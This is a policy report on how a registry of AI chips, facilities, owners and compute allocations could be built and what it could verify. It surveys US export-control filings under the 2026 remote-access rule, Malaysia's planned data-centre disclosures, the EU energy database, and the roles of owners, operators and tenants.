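# Registries of who controls AI compute: how to build one and what it can verify

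## What a compute registry is and what it is for

A compute registry is a maintained record of AI accelerators, the facilities that hold them and the parties that control them. Similar registers exist for cars, company shares and nuclear material, as a 2023 article in the magazine Asterisk pointed out. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that they knew of no central tracking of the millions of AI chips already in existence, only of public estimates.

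An accelerator, or AI chip ("chip" for short), such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. To train a leading model, developers link thousands of chips into a cluster that works as a single computer. The cluster usually sits in one data centre, a building or part of a building with the power and cooling the machines need. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and Scher and Thiergart think only a small fraction of them hold AI chips.

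The company that uses AI chips often owns neither the chips nor the building they are in. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI development runs on chips that the developer rents and reaches over a network ("in the cloud"). They add that, outside China, most of the data centres that could train a large model belong to a few cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. So one H100 chip can have a title owner that bought it, a facility operator that runs the building and a tenant that rents the capacity, and the tenant may be working for somebody else. The chip's actual operator is the party whose instructions it is carrying out at a given moment. The hard question about any registry is how much an entry proves about the actual operator.

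### One chip's route from designer to tenant

Nvidia designs the H100, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs), manufactures it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few firms work at this end of the supply chain. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to print them. Packaging then joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. TSMC also dominates packaging, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

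From there, the chips reach customers by different routes. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, found that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and others from server makers such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which build the chips into complete machines. Others buy through distributors. The few large distributors, mainly TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to the final customer. They sell to many small resellers around the world. A data centre then installs the machine, and a tenant logs in to use it.

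Records are easy to collect where a few firms handle many chips. Convergence Analysis, a research group that assessed a US registration policy in 2024, estimated that Nvidia and AMD together held over 95 per cent of the market for high-end chips, so a duty to register chips at manufacture would need two or three vendors to comply. Most other designers kept their chips and sold cloud access to them. Those chips leave no sales record, so a registry would have to ask the designers about them.

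The serial numbers a registry would record mostly exist already. Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip, where an inspector can read it both electronically and by eye. Sastry and colleagues treated the question of how to add an identifier cheaply, without damaging the chip, as still open. The two views are compatible, since a serial number that works for stocktaking may still be too easy to forge for a registry meant to withstand cheating.

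Chips are harder to trace once they pass beyond resellers. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, wrote that neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials had a reliable means of knowing who held AI chips after export (CNAS, 2024). Outsiders can still identify the owners of most chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown holders. It could place only 15 per cent of the chips in a specific facility, though it looked only for large facilities.

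### TPP, KYC checks and attestation

A count of chips is a poor measure of computing power, because one new chip can do the work of several old ones. US export rules therefore score each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the operation works on. An H100 peaks at about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Multiplying by bit length makes different number formats comparable. A chip that performs 8-bit operations at twice the H100's 16-bit rate gets the same score, because its bit length is half as large.

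Regulators apply the score both to single chips and to totals. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the January 2026 US policy on chip sales to China opened the way for sales of chips with a TPP under 21,000, which includes the H100 at 15,832. The November 2026 US remote-access rule instead sets a threshold of 12 million for total TPP. That equals about 758 H100s, consistent with the figure of about 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). TPP measures only capacity, so an uninstalled chip has the same score as one running at full load.

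In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a supplier checks who a customer is, who owns it and why it wants the service. Banks run these checks on account holders, and Sastry and colleagues want cloud companies to run them on their customers.

An attestation is a statement that a device makes about its identity or state and signs with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone who extracts a chip's key can make another machine impersonate that chip, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips are safe from a capable government.

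### Four kinds of register

People use "chip registry" loosely for at least four different lists.

| Register of | What one line might hold | What the line leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Serial number, model, title owner, site | Who rents the chip |
| Facilities | Address, facility operator, power supply, total computing capacity | Whose chips they are and who uses them |
| Parties | Company, ultimate parent, beneficial owner | How much compute the company has |
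| Allocations | Customer or project, amount of compute, dates | Whether the customer is acting for someone else |

A full compute registry would hold all four and link them, so that a serial number can be traced to a site, the site to an operator, and the operator's books to a customer. Actual schemes tend to begin with one of them. The US reporting order of October 2023 (Executive Order 14110, since revoked) was in effect a register of facilities, because it required companies to report the existence and location of large clusters and the computing power in each.

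Allocations are the least familiar of the four, although cloud companies track them because they often bill by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour). Scher and Thiergart build on this with what they call compute accounting. A data centre records what its chips did, lets an outsider check the record, and shows that the hours left over are too few for a forbidden training run. Suppose a site has 1,000 H100s, which provide 720,000 chip-hours in thirty days, and checked records account for 700,000 of them. By Shavit's figures, a training run the size of GPT-3's takes about 3,640 H100-days, or roughly 87,000 chip-hours, even with every chip running at its peak rate. The remaining 20,000 chip-hours are too few for that run. They could cover nearly a quarter of it, however, with the rest done at other sites, so the accounting has to run across data centres as well as inside them.

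All of these differ from a registry of AI models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database in which developers would enter each finished frontier model before releasing it, along with its size, training data, training compute and safety test results. A developer that trained a model and did not report it would be missing from the model registry, but the chips it owned or rented could still appear in a compute registry.

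An export licence also differs from a registry entry. In licensing, an agency reviews a proposed sale and decides whether to permit it, whereas a registry by itself prohibits nothing. For example, the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, the US agency that administers export controls), moved certain sales to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Licence applications and export filings are useful to a registrar, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that they show cumulative shipments rather than what is on site now.

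### What people want a registry for

Export enforcement agencies are the most obvious users of a registry. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but smugglers evade the restriction on an uncertain scale. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. An agency can't notice that a chip is missing without a register of where chips should be. It also needs a register of parties, because a barred buyer has a strong incentive to buy through a company with another name. Where the law also restricts remote access, as the rule of November 2026 does, a barred company can break it by using a chip from abroad while the chip stays at its registered location, and only a register of allocations could provide evidence of that use.

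To oversee large training runs, a regulator needs to know from the start how chips are allocated. A company with 100,000 chips may be running one large job or a thousand small ones, and the list of its chips is the same either way. Sastry and colleagues concede that a regulator can learn only so much about how chips are used from their location and ownership, and they pair their registry with reports of heavy use from cloud companies and AI developers. The *Asterisk* article suggested that anyone with a large number of chips should preregister each training run. The developer and the data centre would both file, so that the two filings could be checked against each other. For this purpose, a regulator would use a register of facilities mainly to find out whom to ask about training runs.

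Registries for international agreements put more emphasis on chips and facilities, and on whether the lists are complete. Scher and Thiergart argue that a government can be confident that no covert, dangerous AI development is going on if it can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that they are being used for something else. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because hidden sites may be hard to detect, separate sites can increasingly train one model together, and chips come from a narrow supply chain that inspectors can watch. Most designers of such agreements seem to agree, since seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. One of the draft treaties, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require every holder of a cluster above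 a set size to declare it to its own government. The declarations would then be compared with several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors.

The main weakness of this plan is that many chips were sold before any registry existed. Shavit estimated in 2023 that there were hundreds of thousands of them and warned that governments might be unable to find some; Epoch AI's worldwide count is now 20.2 million. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that states should identify existing stockpiles now, before the hardware becomes too difficult to track. It is less clear how much gaps in a registry matter. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that a developer could combine registered chips with old, unregistered ones to exceed a legal threshold for a training run without being detected. But it also notes that training spread across many sites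 is less efficient and needs more hardware in total, which makes it harder to hide from a registry that covers most chips.

The remaining purpose is to show who holds concentrated computing power. Shavit thinks ordinary citizens should worry about private companies that have large quantities of chips and no meaningful oversight. A register of parties that totals chips under each ultimate parent would at least name those companies. But it would mislead, because the big cloud companies would rank near the top regardless of what their customers did, and an AI developer that rents all its computing would not appear at all. To see who can direct a great deal of computing, and not just who bought the machines, the public would need allocation records here too, and these are the records companies will least want to publish.

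### How the proposal developed

In a March 2023 paper, Shavit proposed a "chip-owner directory" to help detect forbidden training runs. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for traces of such training, and they would need a list of chips to draw the sample from. Each holder along the supply chain would be responsible for the chips in its custody, and the most recent holder would answer for any that went missing. Once a chip reached its final owner, the directory would list its number under that owner's name and would be updated if the chip was later resold or damaged.

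In October of that year, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a smaller version that one US agency, BIS, could try. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) proposes that BIS list exported chips, pick some at random every two weeks and have their owners submit them for inspection. They calculated that with a million chips abroad, 229 checks would give 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had not taken 10,000 or more. They thought a pilot might cost less than $1 million.

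In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues widened the plan again, to an international registry in which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. They wanted several questions answered first, including how a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse the records and how far small buyers could be exempt. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered a registry for a possible agreement between the United States and China. Owners and data-centre operators would register their chips and the chips' locations, and each sale would update the entry. They rated this as highly feasible in under a year, but estimated that getting chips to securely report their own locations would take at least two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates a chip registry as feasible in the near term.

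Those ratings cover how hard the registry is to build, and the legal side looks harder. Convergence Analysis found precedents for requiring American companies to report transfers, but none for transfers between two foreign companies, and it expected allies to object if the US government tried to require those reports.

In all four proposals, the registry lists each chip's owner, and Scher and Thiergart add its location. None of the registries lists the chip's tenant. Sastry and colleagues cover tenants separately, through know-your-customer (KYC) checks and usage reports.

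### Recorded, corroborated, verified

A claim in a registry can be *recorded*, *corroborated* or *verified*. Suppose a new bank customer gives her home address. If the clerk only writes it down, the address is recorded. If an electricity bill shows the same address, it is corroborated by an independent record, provided that the electricity company did more than copy down what she told it. If the bank posts a code to the address and she types it in, the address is verified, because she would probably have failed this test if the address were false. A friend living there could still read her the code over the telephone, so strictly the bank has verified that she can get access to post sent there, not that she lives there.

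An entry for a chip is recorded when the registrant (the party that makes the entry and answers for its truth) files it. The manufacturer's sales ledger can corroborate it. An inspector who picks the serial number at random and finds the right chip in the right rack has verified that the chip exists and where it is. The inspection does not establish who uses the chip, so each claim in an entry needs its own grade. The same entry might have a verified location, a corroborated owner and a user who is only recorded.

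The grades also cover only what somebody declared. They therefore address a registry's correctness (whether the declarations are true) but not its completeness (whether everything that should have been declared was). Inspectors can't establish completeness by checking listed chips one by one. If a company declares 5,000 of its 8,000 chips, inspectors could verify every entry and the registry would still be missing 3,000.

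## What governments already make companies record

Companies that make, sell or house AI chips already report a lot about them to governments, although nobody designed the paperwork as a registry. The United States collects the most. It restricts chip exports, so it needs to know where chips go, and since November 2026 it has also wanted to know who rents them.

### What suppliers must find out under the US remote-access rule

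In October 2023, BIS barred suppliers from exporting advanced chips to third countries "for" a company headquartered in China or Macau. It did not say whether renting the chips to such a company counted. According to a commentary in the National Law Review (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top importers of advanced US chips as data centres there rented computing to Chinese customers. BIS responded with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect immediately, on 19 November 2026, while the public could still comment.

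Under the rule, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP of computing. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In export law, "knowing" something includes being aware that it is highly probable.

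To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a supplier has to ask questions. For example, a server maker selling to a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor must find out how the data centre screens its tenants, and whether anyone in China or the other listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls any of them. According to a summary of the rule in the National Law Review (2026), BIS also expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's KYC checks. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

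This presumption is probably the most useful part of the rule for anyone designing a registry. A data centre that withholds information may not get its chips, whereas under an ordinary reporting duty the regulator has nothing to act on when a company stays silent. But the threat only works while the data centre is waiting for a delivery. Afterwards, it can take on a new tenant without telling the server maker.

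To cover changes after a sale, BIS requires suppliers to warn recipients that serving restricted companies above the threshold will need a licence, and that whoever uses or transfers the chips for that purpose must get it (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). This applies even to a company that took no part in the original sale. A data centre must therefore apply for a licence if a change in tenants means it would serve restricted companies above the threshold, but it doesn't have to send BIS a regular list of tenants.

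The KYC records therefore don't form a register. Suppliers keep them on file until BIS asks for them, and a data centre that buys from five suppliers may have given each a different account of its customers on a different date. The information is also second-hand, since suppliers hold only what the data centre passed on from its tenants, so a tenant's ownership is only recorded, in the sense used above.

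Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a data centre whose tenant is not itself restricted but trains models for a restricted company or provides models to one. Operators may therefore have to ask tenants who their customers are, and existing contracts may not require tenants to answer.

### The monthly report

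The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on illegally. There is an exclusion for recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent. A supplier that relies on it must report the transactions to BIS each month, under a new section of the export regulations, 743.10. According to the National Law Review summary, each report must give:

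- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the export classification of the goods
- the product name and SKU (the seller's code for that product)
- the TPP
- the quantity
- the date of the transaction

The reports are due on the first business day of the following month, so the first ones, covering the last days of November, were due on 1 December 2026.

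Of the filings described here, this report is the closest to a register of chips and parties. It ties a quantity of chips to a buyer and to the company at the top of the buyer's corporate group. But it identifies chips by SKU, which specifies only the type of product, and doesn't include serial numbers. If 1,000 chips go to Johor in December and an inspector finds 1,000 of the same model there in June, she can't tell from the report whether they are the same chips. Someone could have resold the first batch and borrowed another for the visit.

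Like other export filings, the report covers sales rather than holdings. A lawful resale within one of the five countries should produce a new report or a licence application, because the rule applies to domestic transfers there. Smugglers will file neither, and nobody has to report at the end of the year which chips are still in the country.

Most of the world's chips fall outside the reporting rule. For the five countries, licence applications should cover the recipients that the monthly reports leave out, so BIS should learn of every lawful new shipment. The applications will not cover chips that arrived before November 2026, because shipments to these countries needed no such licence before then, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A supplier that sends the same chips to Japan or Germany does not have to file under section 743.10, though the Secretary of Commerce can add countries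 to the list.

BIS exempts one kind of computing from the remote-access licence, namely computing used only for commercial recommender systems (software that ranks products or posts for users). A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that this exemption also requires a filing, in which the supplier gives BIS certain information about the arrangement, and that systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software don't qualify. The filing is one of the few in which a company has to state what the chips are for. However, it would not reveal on its own whether the same GPUs were training a language model at night.

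### Ninety days to license existing customers

Some data centres were already renting a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies when BIS published the rule. Those that want to continue need a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027. A pending application isn't enough.

This could give BIS its first broad view of who rents chips from whom. An applicant would presumably have to name its restricted customers and state how much computing each one gets, which is the information a register of allocations would hold. But the information would cover only the data centres that applied, and only at one moment. An operator can also drop its Chinese customers, or keep them and not apply.

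There are two reasons to expect a poor response. First, BIS did not define "significant volume". A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect the phrase to include anything above 12 million TPP, but operators below that figure can't be sure whether it covers them. Second, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS did not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift.

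BIS now says that its 2023 rule already covered exports on behalf of a restricted company that remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS advises companies that broke the rule, on this reading, to disclose it voluntarily. A data centre that built its business around one Chinese tenant would therefore give BIS evidence of a past violation by applying. A government that wants honest declarations about existing chips would do better to offer an amnesty.

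### Chips inside the United States, and a dispute over authority

A restricted company could also rent from a data centre in Virginia, and the rule would not apply. According to the National Law Review commentary, BIS regulates exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip in the United States has not been exported. The rule therefore produces no information about the tenants of American data centres, which hold a large share of the world's AI computing.

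It is also unclear whether BIS has the power to regulate remote access abroad. WilmerHale notes that BIS used to tell cloud companies that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access but that Congress has not passed. That support suggests BIS did not already have the authority.

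BIS bases its answer on the export regulations' definition of a "transfer" within a country, which includes a change in how someone uses an item. BIS treats a data centre as making such a change when it starts to serve restricted companies above the threshold, even though the chips don't move. That reading is possible but hard to reconcile with the earlier advice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable".

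Government agencies may have disagreed about the rule. WilmerHale sees a sign of this in the BIS (2026) announcement, which said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

If a court struck down part of the rule, the monthly report would probably remain in force, since it concerns physical shipments, which BIS has always regulated. The duties concerning tenants are more likely to be struck down, though they are also the ones that would reveal something about the actual operator.

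### The US proposals of 2024

The Commerce Department had earlier proposed two rules that would have covered data centres at home.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The companies and their resellers abroad would have had to verify the identities of foreign customers and their beneficial owners. They would also have had to certify their procedures to the department every year and report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

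In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from American companies that were training very large models or that had, or planned to acquire, very large computing clusters. Its Bureau of Industry and Security would then have sent each company a list of questions. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical peak of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s, with fast links between the machines. The reports would have covered only a handful of companies, but those companies had most of the capacity for frontier training.

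Neither the cluster-reporting rule nor the customer-identification rule was final when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The cluster-reporting rule was based on that order. The customer-identification rule was based on both that order and one Trump had signed in January 2021, so it kept some legal support. The November 2026 rule revived neither. It uses the same idea of checking who owns a cloud customer, but only abroad.

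### Other US export records

Several older filings record the early part of a chip's life. US trade rules reprinted on the site CustomsMobile require foundries to file a report on certain advanced chips they make for "authorized" designers, which BIS has not individually approved but accepts because of where they are based. The report goes with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which set out how foundries and packaging companies should vet their customers. It helps BIS notice a Chinese designer that orders chips through a front company, but it doesn't track the finished chips to a data centre.

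The same part of the regulations has a more general requirement that exporters report twice a year on goods controlled under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries on arms and sensitive technology. BIS's *Part 743* excludes re-exports from this requirement, so a chip that went to Singapore and then to a third country would appear at most once, under Singapore.

The January 2026 policy on sales to China requires more information about users. The Federal Register text requires the recipient in China to run KYC checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. It also limits the exporter's shipments of the product to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers in the United States, so someone has to keep a running count. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that if the recipient will rent the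 chips out, the exporter must identify intended remote users in certain countries. BIS therefore gets the names of some tenants the recipient expects to have before the chips leave, but the recipient may have others a year later.

BIS publishes a list of companies that can receive advanced chips in the United Arab Emirates without a licence. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a company that wants to join must ask BIS for an advisory opinion, even if it is an American company operating there. The list is a small public register, but it doesn't show which companies have received chips.

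An abandoned scheme came closer to a full register of parties. From October 2024, foreign data centres could apply for advance approval to receive chips without individual licences. Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* describes a thorough review of the applicant's physical and cyber security, followed by regular reporting. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule added limits for large cloud companies. One class of approved company could place no more than 25 per cent of its total AI computing power outside a list of favoured countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country not on the list. American companies in this class also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

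To comply, a company would have had to add up the TPP of every advanced chip that it, its parents and its subsidiaries owned, country by country, on fixed reporting dates. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. CustomsMobile still listed these conditions in August 2026, but that November BIS formally repealed both the rule and the approval scheme for data centres. Few governments have set out such an exact method for totalling the compute under one ultimate parent, and a future registry could reuse it.

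### Malaysia asks who is importing the chips

Malaysia is an example of a country that receives chips without keeping a register of them. In March 2025, its trade minister at the time, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said the United States had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Malay Mail's *Malaysia to boost export controls following US scrutiny* (2025) reports that he formed a task force with the digital minister. Singapore had just charged three men in a $390 million fraud case over servers that may have passed through Malaysia to China. Investigators had found no evidence that the chips reached the Malaysian data centre named as their destination.

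In July 2025 Malaysia introduced requirements for the export, transit and transshipment of advanced US chips. To tell whether chips have left illegally, officials also need to know which chips came in, and Malaysia did not have a list of those.

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, admitted to parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and he asked Washington to name the importers. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that the government wanted the names so that it could create records in "the public registry" and watch for later shipments abroad. It isn't clear what that registry would contain or how much of it the public could see. The first American monthly reports, which should name some of those importers, happened to be due the same day.

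A list from the US government would help less than Johari seemed to hope. Where chips went through resellers, an exporter's records may name a distributor rather than the data centre Malaysia needs to identify. Malaysian customs would be better placed to compile a list of imports if importers had to declare chips by model and quantity.

Malaysia plans to collect its own information. Johari said on 12 November that a new law would require data centres to disclose information including their electricity consumption and how many GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) they import. In later written answers published by The Jakarta Post, he said that the requirement would apply only to GPUs under US export control and that the ministry would collect information about customers "on an ongoing basis". The ministry did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China. The Digital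 Ministry expects to bring a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027, subject to government approval.

The plan would record imports but not later sales, so if a data centre imported 2,000 GPUs and quietly sold 500, the register would still show 2,000. Because the duty depends on US export control, the US government would in effect decide what the Malaysian register covers. Chinese-made chips would be missing, even though they can also train models.

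Colocation companies, which provide the building and power for other people's machines, may also have little idea who finally uses the computing. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. A law can override those agreements, but operators can't report what they don't know, so the law would also have to require the tenant that owns or manages the machines to name users. Tan wanted a confidential reporting channel, which would be hard to reconcile with a public registry.

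Malaysia could lose money whether it cracks down on evasion or tolerates it. Data centres accounted for 35.2 per cent of the investment it approved between January and September 2026. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, among other penalties. But CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* reports that on the day Johari asked for the list, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would not accept conditions that kept Chinese companies from investing there. The ministry therefore has little reason to look hard for undeclared Chinese tenants.

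### Registers of electricity use and of model developers

The European Union collects data about data centres as part of its effort to save energy. A 2024 regulation requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database each year. They give the names of the owner and operator, the location, and figures on energy, water and waste heat. The public sees only totals for each country and for the EU as a whole.

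The 500-kilowatt threshold is low enough that the database should include every sizeable commercial AI site in the EU. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at most, so 500 kilowatts would power about 50 servers, or 400 chips. But the reports do not list AI chips, and a hall full of H100s may look much like a bank's data centre that uses as much electricity. Regulators could use the database as a list of sites to ask about, much as they would use Malaysia's electricity figures.

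New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, regulates large developers of frontier models, so it could be a source for a register of parties. It would miss a cloud company that owns 100,000 chips and rents them all out, because such a company develops no models itself.

### Which registers are missing

Governments have made the most progress in identifying the parties involved. BIS will have the names of many buyers and their ultimate parent companies. The EU has the beginnings of a facilities register, and Malaysia plans one. The US monthly reports list chip models and quantities, but none of these schemes tracks individual chips by serial number from one owner to the next.

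Allocation records are the scarcest. Details about tenants are scattered among suppliers' files and licence applications, and mostly cover those with links to China or other embargoed countries. A European or American developer that rents 50,000 chips in Texas does not appear as a tenant in any of these records. The records may be enough for export enforcement, but they would give a regulator almost no information for overseeing large training runs.

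The records are also hard to match. BIS records a buyer and a quantity, while the Malaysian government may soon record a building and its electricity use. Without a common identifier, such as a serial number or an agreed code for each site, an official would have to match the records by company name, and a company could use another name to avoid a match.

| Scheme | Who files, and with whom | Contents | How often | Who may see it | Who checks it |
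|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US monthly report | Supplier, with BIS | Parties, ultimate parents, product, TPP, quantity | Monthly | BIS | BIS, if it chooses to |
| US KYC records | Data centre, with its supplier | Customer screening, ownership links to restricted countries | At each sale | Supplier, and BIS on request | Supplier, which must resolve doubts |
| US licences for existing remote access | Data centre, with BIS | Computing provided to restricted companies | Once, by 17 February 2027 | US licensing officials | BIS, case by case |
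| US licences for chips to China | Exporter, with BIS | Recipient's KYC duties, certain intended remote users | With each application | US licensing officials | BIS, case by case |
| UAE approved list | Recipient, with BIS | Names of approved companies | On request | Anyone | BIS, before approval |
| US cluster reports (proposed in 2024, never in force) | Company with a very large cluster, with BIS | Large clusters and training runs | Quarterly | – | – |
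| Malaysian disclosure law (planned) | Data centre, with the government | Electricity use, imported US-controlled GPUs, customers | Customer data "on an ongoing basis" | Not settled | Not settled |
| EU data-centre database | Facility operator, with the EU database | Owner, operator, location, energy, water | Yearly | Public sees totals only | No list of AI chips to check |

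## Deciding whose control an entry records

The filings described above cover different parties, from a buyer's ultimate parent to a data centre's customers. A registry designer has to choose which of them an entry should treat as controlling the chips. On the simplest form, with one box labelled "controller", several companies could truthfully enter their own names for many clusters, because one can sell the chips, another can cut off their power and a third decides what they compute.

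BIS had to deal with this in January 2025, when it revised its validated end-user programme, the since-repealed scheme for approving foreign data centres in advance. It reorganised the programme to allow for sites where different companies own the building, guard it, own the computing hardware, handle "logical security" (accounts, passwords and network access) and use the machines (Mondaq, 2025). That list is still a good starting point for a registry, although it leaves out who financed the chips, who sits at the top of each corporate group and who the customer is working for.

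### From the title owner to the person at the keyboard

The title owner can sell the chips, pledge them for a loan or refuse to renew a lease. While a lease runs, the owner usually has no say in which models the tenant trains, and an owner that bought chips as an investment may not have a login. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* relays a Wall Street Journal report of a case where ownership and use were separate. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips (the Nvidia generation after the H100) through a Southeast Asian company, Aolani Cloud. Aolani said that its customers do not own the chips or have any claims over them. ByteDance therefore couldn't sell the chips, but it might use all of their computing time.

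A lender that takes chips as security also has some control over them. It can normally seize them if the borrower defaults, and it may forbid the borrower to sell them in the meantime, but it can't start a training run. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, Aolani had about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, the new cluster would cost around $2.5 billion, and it was unclear who was funding it.

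Lenders are still worth recording because they keep precise paperwork. In November 2026, Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips for a loan of 96 million yuan, and the bank's filing gave the rack's serial number. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg's reporters entered that number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese firm Gigabyte had made the rack. They could not have traced the rack this way from the US monthly reports, which have no serial numbers.

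The ultimate parent and the beneficial owner control chips only through the companies they control. They can replace directors, order a subsidiary to drop a customer, or sell the subsidiary with its chips. But they usually can't log in, and in a large group they may not know what a given cluster is doing. The two can also be from different countries. Another firm at the same Shanghai site, Shanghai Kezhan, has a parent in Tokyo called NeXPower Japan. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data center linked to Alice Huang* cites a report by the Chinese outlet Caixin that Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, controls NeXPower. She formerly controlled Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the United States is investigating over suspected chip smuggling and that denies wrongdoing. So a register of parent companies would list Kezhan under Japan, but a register of beneficial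 owners would list it under Huang.

The facility operator can cut the power, keep people out of the hall and stop a machine from leaving, but it can't normally see what the machines are computing. Researchers often group this role with the sale of cloud services. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and counts a company as an operator if it either ran the site or provided cloud services there. It estimates that American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, or 48 per cent weighted by investment. That is a reasonable guide to where the US government has a company it can pressure. A registry needs a finer distinction, because the paper treats both Equinix and Amazon Web Services as operators by default, although Equinix mainly rents out space and power and can turn off a hall, while Amazon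 Web Services sells computing and can close an account.

Whoever holds administrator access can create and delete accounts, install software and stop a running job. Unless the machines have special protection, an administrator can often read the data on them too. The administrator may be the owner's staff, a contractor or the tenant, depending on how the tenant rents. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) describes the usual cloud arrangement, in which the customer does not manage most of the hardware but controls the operating systems, storage and applications. A customer that rents whole "bare-metal" servers has most of an administrator's powers over them. Administrator is probably the role outsiders know least about, because a company can hand over a password without a sale, a new lease or an invoice.

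The cloud seller decides who gets an account and how much capacity, and it can suspend a customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that billing records and basic technical data are probably enough for the seller to tell a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model, and to estimate how much compute the run used. It also argues that, without access to the customer's code and data, the seller can't currently find out what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

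The tenant directs the chips from day to day, choosing the software, the data and the model to train. But it can't sell the hardware, and if the cloud seller closes its account, it keeps only its own files. The tenant may be working for a customer of its own, who specifies the model, pays for it and receives it. That customer can end the work by withdrawing its funding, even though it may have no account on the machines and no contract with their owner.

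Finally, an engineer submits the job. She can start and stop it within the quota her employer sets, and her employer can revoke her login at any time. Her name in a log is useful after an incident, but it is weak evidence of who wanted the work done.

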